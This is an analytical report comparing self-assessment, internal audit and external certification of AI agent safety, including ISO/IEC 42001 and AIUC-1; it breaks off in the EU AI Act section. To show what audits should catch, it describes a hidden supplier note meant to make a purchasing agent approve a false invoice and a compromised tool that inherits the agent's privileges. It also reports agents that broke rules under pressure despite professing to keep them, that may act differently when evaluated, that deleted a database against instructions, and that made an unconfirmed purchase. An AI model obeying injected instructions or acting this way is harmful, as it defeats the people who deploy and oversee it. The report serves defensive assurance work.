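# Self-assessment, independent internal review and external audit of AI agent safety standards: independence, cost and credibility

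## What it means to assess an AI agent against a safety standard

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems with limited supervision. A safety standard is a written set of checkable requirements for an agent or the organisation running it. An organisation can support a claim that its agent meets a standard in three ways. In self-assessment, the people who build or operate the agent check it themselves. In independent internal review, the organisation has the agent checked by an internal team that did not build it and reports separately. In external audit, a separate organisation checks the agent against stated criteria.

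### What an AI agent is

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of evaluation methods, builds on a spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. The European Union's AI Act does not define an agent, although according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The working definitions are still similar. The one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers any AI that plans, works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents.

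An agent has at least two parts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the harness. The model is a large language model that has no memory between calls and cannot act on its own. The harness is the software around it, which manages the tools and the memory and runs a loop: it gives the model the current state, carries out the action the model selects, returns the result and starts again. Many agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a company other than the agent's developer may have built.

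The loop lets an agent cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm only when a person acts on its output. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, draws this contrast.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that compares orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any that disagree. A supplier could hide an instruction in a note, telling the agent to treat a mismatch as already approved. The agent must treat the note only as information from the supplier and still flag the mismatch.

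### Why an agent is harder to assess than a fixed product

Unlike a laboratory testing a kettle, an assessor of AI agents cannot assume that what was tested will behave the same way tomorrow. Wiedmann and colleagues ran a coding agent in 432 configurations on each of four scientific tasks, five times per configuration. They found that about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. The tasks came from astrophysics and genomics and measured skill, not safety, so the figure may not apply to other work, such as processing invoices. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an agent that operates a computer, which solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries but only about 36% on all ten.

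This matters a lot for rare failures. If the purchasing agent obeys a hidden instruction in one run out of a hundred, and the runs are independent, ten test runs will show no failure about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). An assessor who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once needs about 300 runs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of this kind of unsteadiness. For each task they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so the score reflects predictability rather than skill. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability on their full set of measures. They contrast this with aviation and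 nuclear power, where certification requires a system to behave consistently and regulators set explicit numbers for catastrophic failure.

Rabanser and colleagues also list agents that were judged capable in internal assessments but then failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These cases show that internal checks can miss serious faults, but not that outsiders would have caught them.

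Permissions also make an agent difficult to assess, because the same model with the same instructions is a minor risk if it can only read invoices and a large one if it can pay them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate. An assessor who examined the agent without its connections would have found little to object to.

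An agent can also fail without an attacker. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from the US standards institute, separates attacks through hostile data, such as the supplier's note, from harmful actions that a model takes without hostile input. An example of the second kind would be a purchasing agent that approved doubtful invoices because its operators had rewarded it for keeping the queue short. A test made up only of hidden instructions would miss this failure.

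The underlying model also changes often. Providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release and sometimes update hosted models without clear notice, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses. In a small manual trial reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from one model passed every test one day and failed a safety-related test the next, although the model version was the same. Either an unannounced change by the provider or ordinary variation between runs could explain the failure, and a customer can't easily tell which it was.

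Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested replacement more carefully. They gave three openly available models the same role description, memory and rules, and tested them on 12 workplace scenarios, each from a different regulated field. Each scenario had eight versions, which varied the kind of pressure to break a rule and whether the prompt explicitly ordered compliance. A follow-up message then challenged the agent's decision. With four set-ups and five repeats of each of the 96 versions, there were 5,760 runs across the three models. Reloading the same model made no significant difference, but replacing it changed the rate of compliance significantly in two of three pairings, by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points. Both shifts are small, and the weaker one is barely distinguishable from zero because its confidence interval starts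 at 0.1 points and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Before each scenario, the researchers asked how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. All three models' answers expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, yet with the shared role and memory in place, the models broke those rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. An assessment based only on asking the agents about their conduct would have passed all three. Watching an agent act provides better evidence, though still imperfect, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may change their behaviour while being evaluated.

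### Standards for organisations and standards for behaviour

Some standards apply to the organisation. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard's 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives, govern the organisation's processes, while context, contract or law defines which risks are unacceptable. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation has a documented and audited process for handling AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that certification does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same point about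 AI that controls physical equipment.

Other standards apply to the system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue guides an assessor step by step through a single AI application under six headings, including reliability, safety and security. A behavioural requirement for the purchasing agent might be that it flags every invoice that differs from the order, whatever the supplier's note contains. Standards written specifically for agents are newer, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists the immaturity of the relevant standards as one of the factors that make agents riskier.

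A company can satisfy either kind without satisfying the other. It could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its purchasing agent obeyed hidden instructions. It could also have an agent that passes every behavioural test this month but no procedure for retesting it when the model changes. Because models change often, this second gap is serious, and it is the best argument for giving weight to management systems even though they reveal little about any one agent.

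Conformity, the meeting of a standard's requirements, is a narrower thing than safety. In their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, ISO/IEC (2020) define conformity assessment as the demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, and a specified requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated. Hazards that nobody thought to write down fall outside it. Engineers often mark the difference with two questions, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats. Verification asks "did I build the system right?", that is, to its specification. Validation asks "did I build the right system?", that is, one that meets the needs of its users and of society. (ISO/IEC 17000 uses the same two words in another sense, for confirming claims about past results and about intended future use.)

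A badly chosen pass mark can also let an unsafe agent meet a standard. A standard that required 99% compliance would pass an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide that kind of harm.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself or something it provides. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in what is being assessed, as when a buyer checks a supplier. The standard also includes regulators who protect consumers in this category. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

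In this vocabulary, the statement issued after an assessment is called a declaration if it comes from a first party and a certification if it comes from a third party. A third party's statement about an assessor's own competence and impartiality is called an accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets the rules for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, classes that certification as a third-party activity.

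Independent internal review falls into the same category as self-assessment. Both are first-party assessments because the same organisation provides the agent and checks it. An internal audit by an outside consultant is also first-party if the consultant acts on the organisation's behalf and under its control, because the category depends on who controls the assessor rather than who employs them.

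That classification does not distinguish a programmer who checks her own work from a separate team with authority to stop a release. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, recommends that audits look for, among other things, internal review by a decision-maker who has sufficient power and took no direct part in developing or operating the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank review by a second team above self-review but below review by an outside firm.

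### Independence, cost and credibility

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this definition is too narrow for agents, and they split independence into three parts.

One part is who controls and pays the assessor. The lowest level of their scale is review by the agent's own operators. The next is review by a second team under the same management, followed by review by a separate firm that the assessed organisation hires and pays, known as the auditee-pays model. The highest level is review by an assessor that somebody else appoints and pays, and that can enforce its rights of access. An internal team that reports to the board rather than to the product's managers would seem to belong slightly above the second level, although the team and those managers still have the same employer.

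Independence also depends on which tools and models the assessor and the assessed share. Suppose an internal audit team uses a second AI agent to re-check the purchasing agent's matches, and both agents run on the same model family. A hidden instruction that misleads the first will tend to mislead the second. This can happen even if everyone is honest, and an outside firm that uses the same model has the same weakness. A plain program that compares the figures on the order, the invoice and the receipt does not share the model's weaknesses, though it can still make errors if it reads the same faulty data feed.

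The last part of an assessment is establishing who could have altered the evidence. The agent's own account of its conduct is the weakest evidence. Logs that the agent cannot edit are better, but a person with access to the host machine may still be able to rewrite them. Signed records deposited with an outside witness expose later changes, and specialised hardware can make it hard to fabricate a record. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that an unaltered record can still be incomplete. For example, a log that stops halfway through the month may be authentic, but it is evidence only about the first half.

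Strength in one part of an audit does not make up for weakness in another. If an auditor appointed by a regulator ran the developer's own model on the agent's own reports, the auditor would have little real independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit by its weakest part, a rule they defend with a mathematical model.

Cost has four parts. The most visible is the assessor's fee. The second is the time staff spend collecting documents, building test environments and answering questions, even when no outsider is involved. The third is delay, because a release may have to wait for the result, and wait again after the next change of model. The fourth is the risk that an assessor who sees model internals, customer data or unrepaired weaknesses could leak them. ISO/IEC's (2025) rules for certifiers include an annex on calculating audit time and separate clauses on confidentiality.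 Exposure can also affect the quality of an assessment. An industry group told the NTIA that compulsory publication of internal assessments would make companies examine themselves less thoroughly. The group's members had an interest in avoiding publication, but the worry is reasonable.

We also need to distinguish deserved credibility, which is how far a reader is justified in relying on a finding, from perceived credibility, which is how far people do rely on it. The NTIA judged in March 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones and benefited from better access to relevant material. It also thought that organisations might be more forgiving of themselves, and that the public would not trust the results without independence. A thorough internal review may therefore deserve more trust than it gets. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can get more trust than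 it deserves, if a buyer takes it as proof that the purchasing agent will ignore a supplier's hidden note.

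## How each route is carried out and what evidence it leaves

Suppose a software company sells the purchasing agent to other businesses, and a customer asks for proof that a supplier cannot use a hidden note to get a false invoice approved. The company could use any of the three routes, which differ in who looks for the failure and what the customer can read afterwards.

### Self-assessment

The least demanding option is to complete a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation for computer security, keeps a public list, the STAR Registry, where providers of cloud and AI services document their security and privacy controls. Its AI programme, STAR for AI, is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 control objectives. At Level 1, the provider assesses itself. Its staff answer a standard set of questions drawn from the matrix, explain how they meet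 the controls, and publish the answers in the registry.

For the purchasing agent, a security engineer might answer that the company screens incoming documents for hostile instructions, and name the filter it uses. The customer can compare this answer with those of other providers and hold the company responsible if it turns out to be false. But the customer doesn't learn how often hostile instructions get past the filter, because no one has to run the agent to fill in the form.

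Microsoft has published a more detailed self-assessment of its Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that developers put around an agent to enforce rules and keep logs. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) grades the toolkit against NIST's voluntary risk framework. A disclaimer at the top describes it as an internal mapping, not a certification or third-party audit.

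The assessors listed source files, documentation, speed measurements and rule templates under each of 19 headings, then gave each heading one of three grades. "Fully addressed" required production-ready code with tests and documentation. "Partially addressed" meant that the core features existed but had documented limits. "Gap" meant that no code or documentation dealt with the heading. They graded the toolkit "fully addressed" on 12 headings, "partially addressed" on 7 and "gap" on none.

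That scale makes it very hard to record a gap. The toolkit earned a partial grade for workforce diversity and expertise based on four documents, including a contributor guide and a code of conduct. It also earned a partial grade for impacts on individuals, although the assessors listed five things missing, including a method of detecting bias. The grading is also coarse. NIST's framework has 19 categories divided into 72 subcategories. Microsoft gives each category, which it calls a "subcategory", a single grade, so a weakness in one part of a category may not show.

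Still, unlike many certificates, the document lets readers check that a claimed feature exists, because it cites files, often with line numbers, in code that anyone can open. It is harder to tell whether the feature works. For example, Microsoft says the toolkit's detector of hostile instructions looks for 12 or more pattern families, but a customer can infer little from that number about the share of attacks the detector stops. A company that builds its purchasing agent with the toolkit also still has to assess the agent.

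A company could produce much better evidence by testing the agent's behaviour directly. It could run the agent about 300 times on invoices with hidden notes, and publish the model version, the permissions, the wording of the notes and every result. Outsiders could then repeat the test, but they would still have to trust that the company had chosen difficult notes and had not left out the bad runs.

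### Internal audit

Large organisations usually carry out independent internal review through internal audit. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board and so does not depend on the managers whose product is under review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers of frontier models could use internal audit. The auditors study the organisation, identify its risks, list everything they could examine and propose a plan. Once the board approves the plan, they carry out the reviews and report back.

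A review can cover the model, the systems around it or the company's decisions. For the purchasing agent, a model-level review would test whether the model obeys hidden notes. A system-level review would check that the logs record every approval and that someone is alerted when the agent approves a mismatched invoice. A governance-level review would identify who can release a new version and who can overrule a failed test. Gomez and colleagues judge that model-level reviews give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but that this evidence goes out of date fastest. Findings about governance last longer because decision rights rarely change.

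Internal auditors can in principle have access to nearly everything, including code, logs, incident records and staff, with less risk of a leak than outside auditors. Their independence is easier to doubt. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief audit executive inside the company direct specialists from outside. However, their paper is a design study and does not measure how many faults internal auditors find.

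Financial firms often place another review between the developers and internal audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, described this arrangement in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The agent's owner assesses it first. A function separate from development then challenges the test plan, the pass marks and the conditions for release. Finally, internal audit checks whether the controls and governance are well designed and, where relevant, whether they work.

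AIUC also advises reviewers not to rely on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match how it reached an action. It recommends recording what the agent received, which tools it called and with what results, which permissions it used and what a human approved. From these records, an internal auditor could see that the supplier's note arrived, the agent then called the approval tool, and no human signed off.

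Customers rarely see the evidence from an internal review, because internal audit reports normally go to the board. A customer who is told only that "internal audit found no major problems" has an unsupported summary, though the report itself may be the best evidence anyone has. The company could instead show the customer the report under a confidentiality agreement.

### Degrees of separation in IEC 61508

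IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronic safety systems of machines and industrial plants, requires a more independent reviewer when the danger is greater. It defines three degrees of independence. An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and resources.

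The standard rates safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, and each step up allows dangerous failures about a tenth as often. The assessor must be at least an independent person for SIL 1, an independent person or department for SIL 2, an independent department or organisation for SIL 3, and an independent organisation for SIL 4. For SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option applies where the design is complex or novel, the technology is new, or the team lacks experience with similar designs. Most AI agents would meet at least one of those conditions.

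Under IEC 61508, a large firm's own assessors can count as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from the developers'. The standard therefore distinguishes degrees of independence within first-party review, which ISO/IEC 17000 treats as a single category.

The scale was designed around injuries and deaths, so it does not directly fit an agent that can only lose money. A company could still require more independent review for agents that could do more harm. For example, it might let a colleague of the developers review an agent that only reads invoices, but require a separate unit to review one that pays them.

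### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

For ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an outside certifier examines how a company manages its AI. The company first identifies whether it produces, provides or uses AI, and decides which activities the certificate should cover. In stage 1, the certifier reads the documents and reviews the design of the management system. In stage 2, it checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

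In the purchasing agent's case, the stage 1 auditor might find a rule that staff must retest the agent whenever its model changes. In stage 2, the auditor would pick some past changes, ask for the test records and interview the people responsible. The auditor would not normally test the agent by sending it a hidden note. The customer usually receives the certificate and its scope but not the audit report. From these, the customer can infer that the company had a working management system for the activities named in the scope.

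ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for certifiers on impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability, financing and auditors' technical knowledge of AI, according to *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, a summary by iTeh Standards, which sells standards. These rules supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars certifiers from offering consultancy on those systems.

National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check that certifiers follow the rules. One method is the witness audit, in which the accreditation body watches a certifier audit a real client. INAB, the Irish body, tells its observers not to interfere with the audit and normally to keep their questions until the end.

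A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification picks its certifier and pays the fee, so the certification ranks the same as any other review by a hired firm on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of control and payment. An accredited certifier does have a reason to resist pressure from a client, because it can lose its accreditation if it breaks the rules.

### AIUC-1 certification

AIUC-1 is a standard for the agent itself. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine a standard, audits and insurance (Goldman, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. He has also written a useful independent critique of the scheme.

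An assessment begins with the vendor setting its scope. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the first audit firm in the scheme, explains that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools, data flows and uses the assessment covers. Our software company could get certification for a version that only flags invoices, and sell customers a version that also pays those invoices.

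The company then gathers its policies and technical records, and fixes whatever is missing. Sources differ on who helps with this. According to Schellman, AIUC carries out a first gap assessment and works with the company to close the gaps. According to *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, from the accounting firm Sensiba, Sensiba as auditor works with the company to collect evidence and identify gaps before testing begins. Early help can make the agent safer. But on Schellman's account, AIUC later tests an agent whose safeguards it helped to repair, which is close to the consultancy that ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers of management systems to provide.

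AIUC then runs adversarial tests, in which it tries to make the agent misbehave. Its response to the Financial Stability Board gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. Under control D003, which covers safeguards, the vendor shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the transaction limits and the records of each tool call, and it may add human approval for sensitive actions. Under control D004, a tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its purpose. The purchasing agent could have perfect settings under D003 and still fail D004 if a hidden note led it to misuse a tool it has permission to use.

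*AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, reports that certification involves more than 5,000 of these scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack. Running so many scenarios is good for finding common weaknesses but much less good for finding a rare failure in one kind of scenario. If the purchasing agent failed at random in 1% of all runs, AIUC could expect about 50 failures from running 5,000 scenarios once each. But if the agent failed only on one kind of hidden note, and only once in a hundred tries, a single run of that scenario would miss the fault 99% of the time.

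The vendor fixes the weaknesses that the tests uncover, the auditor evaluates all the evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate. This takes most organisations four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent. The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months. The standard changes quarterly, so customers have reason to check which version applied.

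Because models change often, quarterly testing is clearly better than a yearly surveillance audit, but it still leaves a gap if the company replaces the model the day after a test. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a change of model, instructions, tools, permissions or transaction limits should trigger a targeted reassessment, which would mostly close this gap. According to Mindgard, AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for a failed retest.

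AIUC-1 relies on testing more under some headings than others. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the controls against catastrophic misuse and cyber-attacks call for a vendor to "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind the safety and society headings, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly results and the exact tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered.

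The customer should therefore ask for the report as well as the badge. A good report would show how often the purchasing agent obeyed hidden notes sent by testers, what the company then changed, and how the agent did when tested again. This is direct evidence about the customer's question, but it is not proof of safety. Fin says certification does not guarantee that an agent is safe, and describes it as a check of controls and testing at one point in time. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani was less careful, saying in an announcement by Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy".

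### The link to SOC 2

Many business customers already ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the supplier's general controls, such as who can access its data and how it handles changes. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, governs the scheme. SOC 2 does not cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 addresses, although KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the SOC 2 criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

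In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that links AIUC-1 to the SOC 2 examination. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The two schemes complement each other well for the purchasing agent, because the accountants can check who can change its permissions or delete its logs, and the adversarial tests can show how it responds to a hidden note.

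Accountants must also follow their profession's rules on independence, but those rules don't bind AIUC. In early November, Sensiba (2026) still described the auditor as reviewing code, configuration and logs while AIUC conducts the technical tests.

### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser considers this the scheme's most serious weakness and cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC tests strictly, it could lose a certified client and a possible policyholder. The auditor also has a reason to be lenient, because the vendor chooses it and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the scheme with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their securities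 and ratings became inflated.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. Dattani argued this in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, whose host has invested in AIUC. He said insurers do not want lax requirements, because they pay for the failures, or needlessly heavy ones, because nobody would then buy the insurance. The price and availability of AIUC's cover depend on the audit results (Insurance Journal, 2025). This differs from the position of the credit-rating agencies, which did not have to compensate investors each time a highly rated security defaulted.

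The strength of the reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million and that AIUC says other insurers back them. Mindgard, relying on media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. By this account, AIUC designs the cover and sets the price, while a licensed partner issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are.

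In an invented example, the software company pays $100,000 for a policy, AIUC keeps $15,000 of that payment, and the purchasing agent then approves $5 million in false invoices that the policy covers. The partner pays the $5 million, while AIUC stands to lose some commission, its reputation and perhaps the partner's future business. If Mindgard's account is right, AIUC has a reason to test strictly, but a weaker one than its founders' reply suggests. The reason is weaker still when a company buys the certificate without insurance, because its failures produce no claims.

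The partner insurer has the stronger incentive, because its own money is at risk. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument for compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their risk assessments. A customer could therefore ask who would pay a claim, and whether that insurer has examined the test results itself.

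Other participants also have ties to the scheme. Schellman audited Fieldguide's agents for their AIUC-1 certificate, and Fieldguide's software supports AIUC-1 audits by other firms. The Cloud Security Alliance contributes to the standard and lets certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its STAR Registry, where the mark may appear beside answers that nobody outside the company has checked. These ties do not show that any test was lenient, but they do mean that favourable comments on AIUC-1 often come from organisations with an interest in its success.

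### Who accredits the AIUC-1 auditors

The audit firm Schellman (2026) announced that it was the first "authorized" auditor of AIUC-1, and mentioned in the same statement that ANAB had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. The British standards and certification company BSI, on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, advertises accreditation by ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA next to its AIUC-1 service. The accreditations that both firms cite are for ISO/IEC 42001, though a reader could easily conclude from them that national accreditation bodies oversee AIUC-1 audits.

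Zeltser reports that AIUC itself accredits the AIUC-1 auditors, and Sensiba calls AIUC "the accrediting body". When Sensiba announced its provisional accreditation, it listed Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other firms in the scheme. Sensiba then audited Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, while AIUC observed. Sensiba had full accreditation by November 2026.

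This witness audit resembles those that INAB carries out, but INAB does not write the standard, test the client's product or sell the client insurance. An auditor who thought one of AIUC's tests was too weak would have to raise the matter with AIUC, which controls the auditor's accreditation. Oversight by a national accreditation body would remove that problem, although the vendor would still choose and pay the auditor.

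### The AI Assurance Levels

A customer of the purchasing agent also depends on the company that built the underlying model, and outsiders know much less about that company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. A higher level means that the audit deserves more confidence, not that the developer is safer.

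At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mainly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, auditors would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

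A developer may claim that the model behind the purchasing agent is the one the auditor tested. At AAL-1, the auditor might have to accept the developer's word. With the fuller access of AAL-2, the auditor could check the claim against internal release records and staff interviews. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, are well placed to make such checks. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out the possibility that the developer had forged the records.

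Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when any of them is no longer met. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when moving between audit work and the industry, and they want standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. AIUC-1 was not designed for the AAL scale, but it would sit nearer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 because it covers one product, in a scope that the vendor chooses.

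Brundage and colleagues base their proposed levels on current practice in AI and experience in other industries, but they do not measure how many more faults auditors find at each level. Several contributors, including Dattani of AIUC, work for organisations that assess AI systems and so stand to gain from more auditing. The scale is still useful because "audited" can describe anything from a review of the company's own documents to an investigation that checks everything the company says.

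### Evidence and gaps by route

The table sets out what a customer of the purchasing agent could obtain from each route.

| Route | Evidence it leaves | Typical gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment by questionnaire (STAR for AI Level 1) | Public answers to standard questions about controls | Nobody has to run the agent, and no outsider checks the answers |
| Self-assessment with cited files (Microsoft's toolkit) | Grades, admitted limits, and references to code that readers can open | The company sets its own grading scale; a feature may exist and still not stop attacks |
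| Internal audit | A report to the board, based on logs, code, incident records and interviews | Customers rarely see the report; the reviewers and developers share an employer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A three-year certificate with a stated scope and yearly surveillance audits | The certificate does not show how a particular agent behaves; the company chooses and pays the certifier |
| AIUC-1 certification | A 12-month certificate, an audit report, and test results renewed at least quarterly | The vendor chooses the scope and the auditor; AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, accredits the auditors and sells insurance; rare failures can escape the tests |
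| Audit of a frontier developer at AAL-1 | Findings about a particular system, based largely on information from the developer | The auditor takes much on trust and may miss risks elsewhere in the company |

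## What laws and voluntary agreements accept as proof

Self-assessment is the most common method in government rules for checking general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build products on, such as the language model inside the purchasing agent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collects 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow an independent third party.

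A law is good evidence of what a government will accept as proof but much weaker evidence of what works, because lawmakers also consider cost, industry pressure and the shortage of qualified assessors.

### Counting provisions in twenty jurisdictions

The sample covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Schwab and colleagues chose places that host no developer of frontier models, which excludes the United States and China. They read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills dated up to 30 July 2026. A provision counted if it directed an identified party to measure or check something and specified what. A duty to hold a yearly audit did not count if the text left open what the auditors should examine.

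Each section of a document normally became one record, and a record could include more than one kind of assessor. A section that lets a company choose between checking itself and hiring an outside firm therefore counts toward both the 90 records with self-assessment and the 30 with an independent third party. Whatever the overlap, at least 60 records (90 − 30) include self-assessment but no independent third party, and at least 16 (136 − 90 − 30) include neither.

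These counts show how much text deals with a subject, not how strict the text is. A long set of guidelines can contribute more provisions than a statute, and the Australian state of New South Wales alone supplies 13 of the 136. Only six provisions are in binding law; the other 130 are in guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. Four of the six require an evaluation, and only two apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. The study is therefore better evidence of what governments suggest than of what they enforce, and Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from their sample to other countries.

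They also found that most of the provisions name a kind of test but set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. A company that assesses itself under such a rule also decides what counts as passing, much as Microsoft did when it graded its own toolkit.

Governments that ask for outside assessment tend to rely on older systems of supervision. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial firms to have qualified external parties review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Dubai's financial free zone accredits certification bodies through its data protection commissioner. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. This pattern suggests that some governments settle for self-assessment because they have nobody in place to approve outside assessors, not because they think companies check themselves well.

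Eleven jurisdictions have set up their own government evaluation bodies, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot make a company change a model.

### Internal control and notified bodies in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" of every high-risk AI system before it goes on sale, but the provider can often carry out the assessment itself. Article 43 sets out who has to do it.

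The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, when that law requires a third party to assess the product. The provider follows the existing procedure for the product, so outside assessment is the norm.

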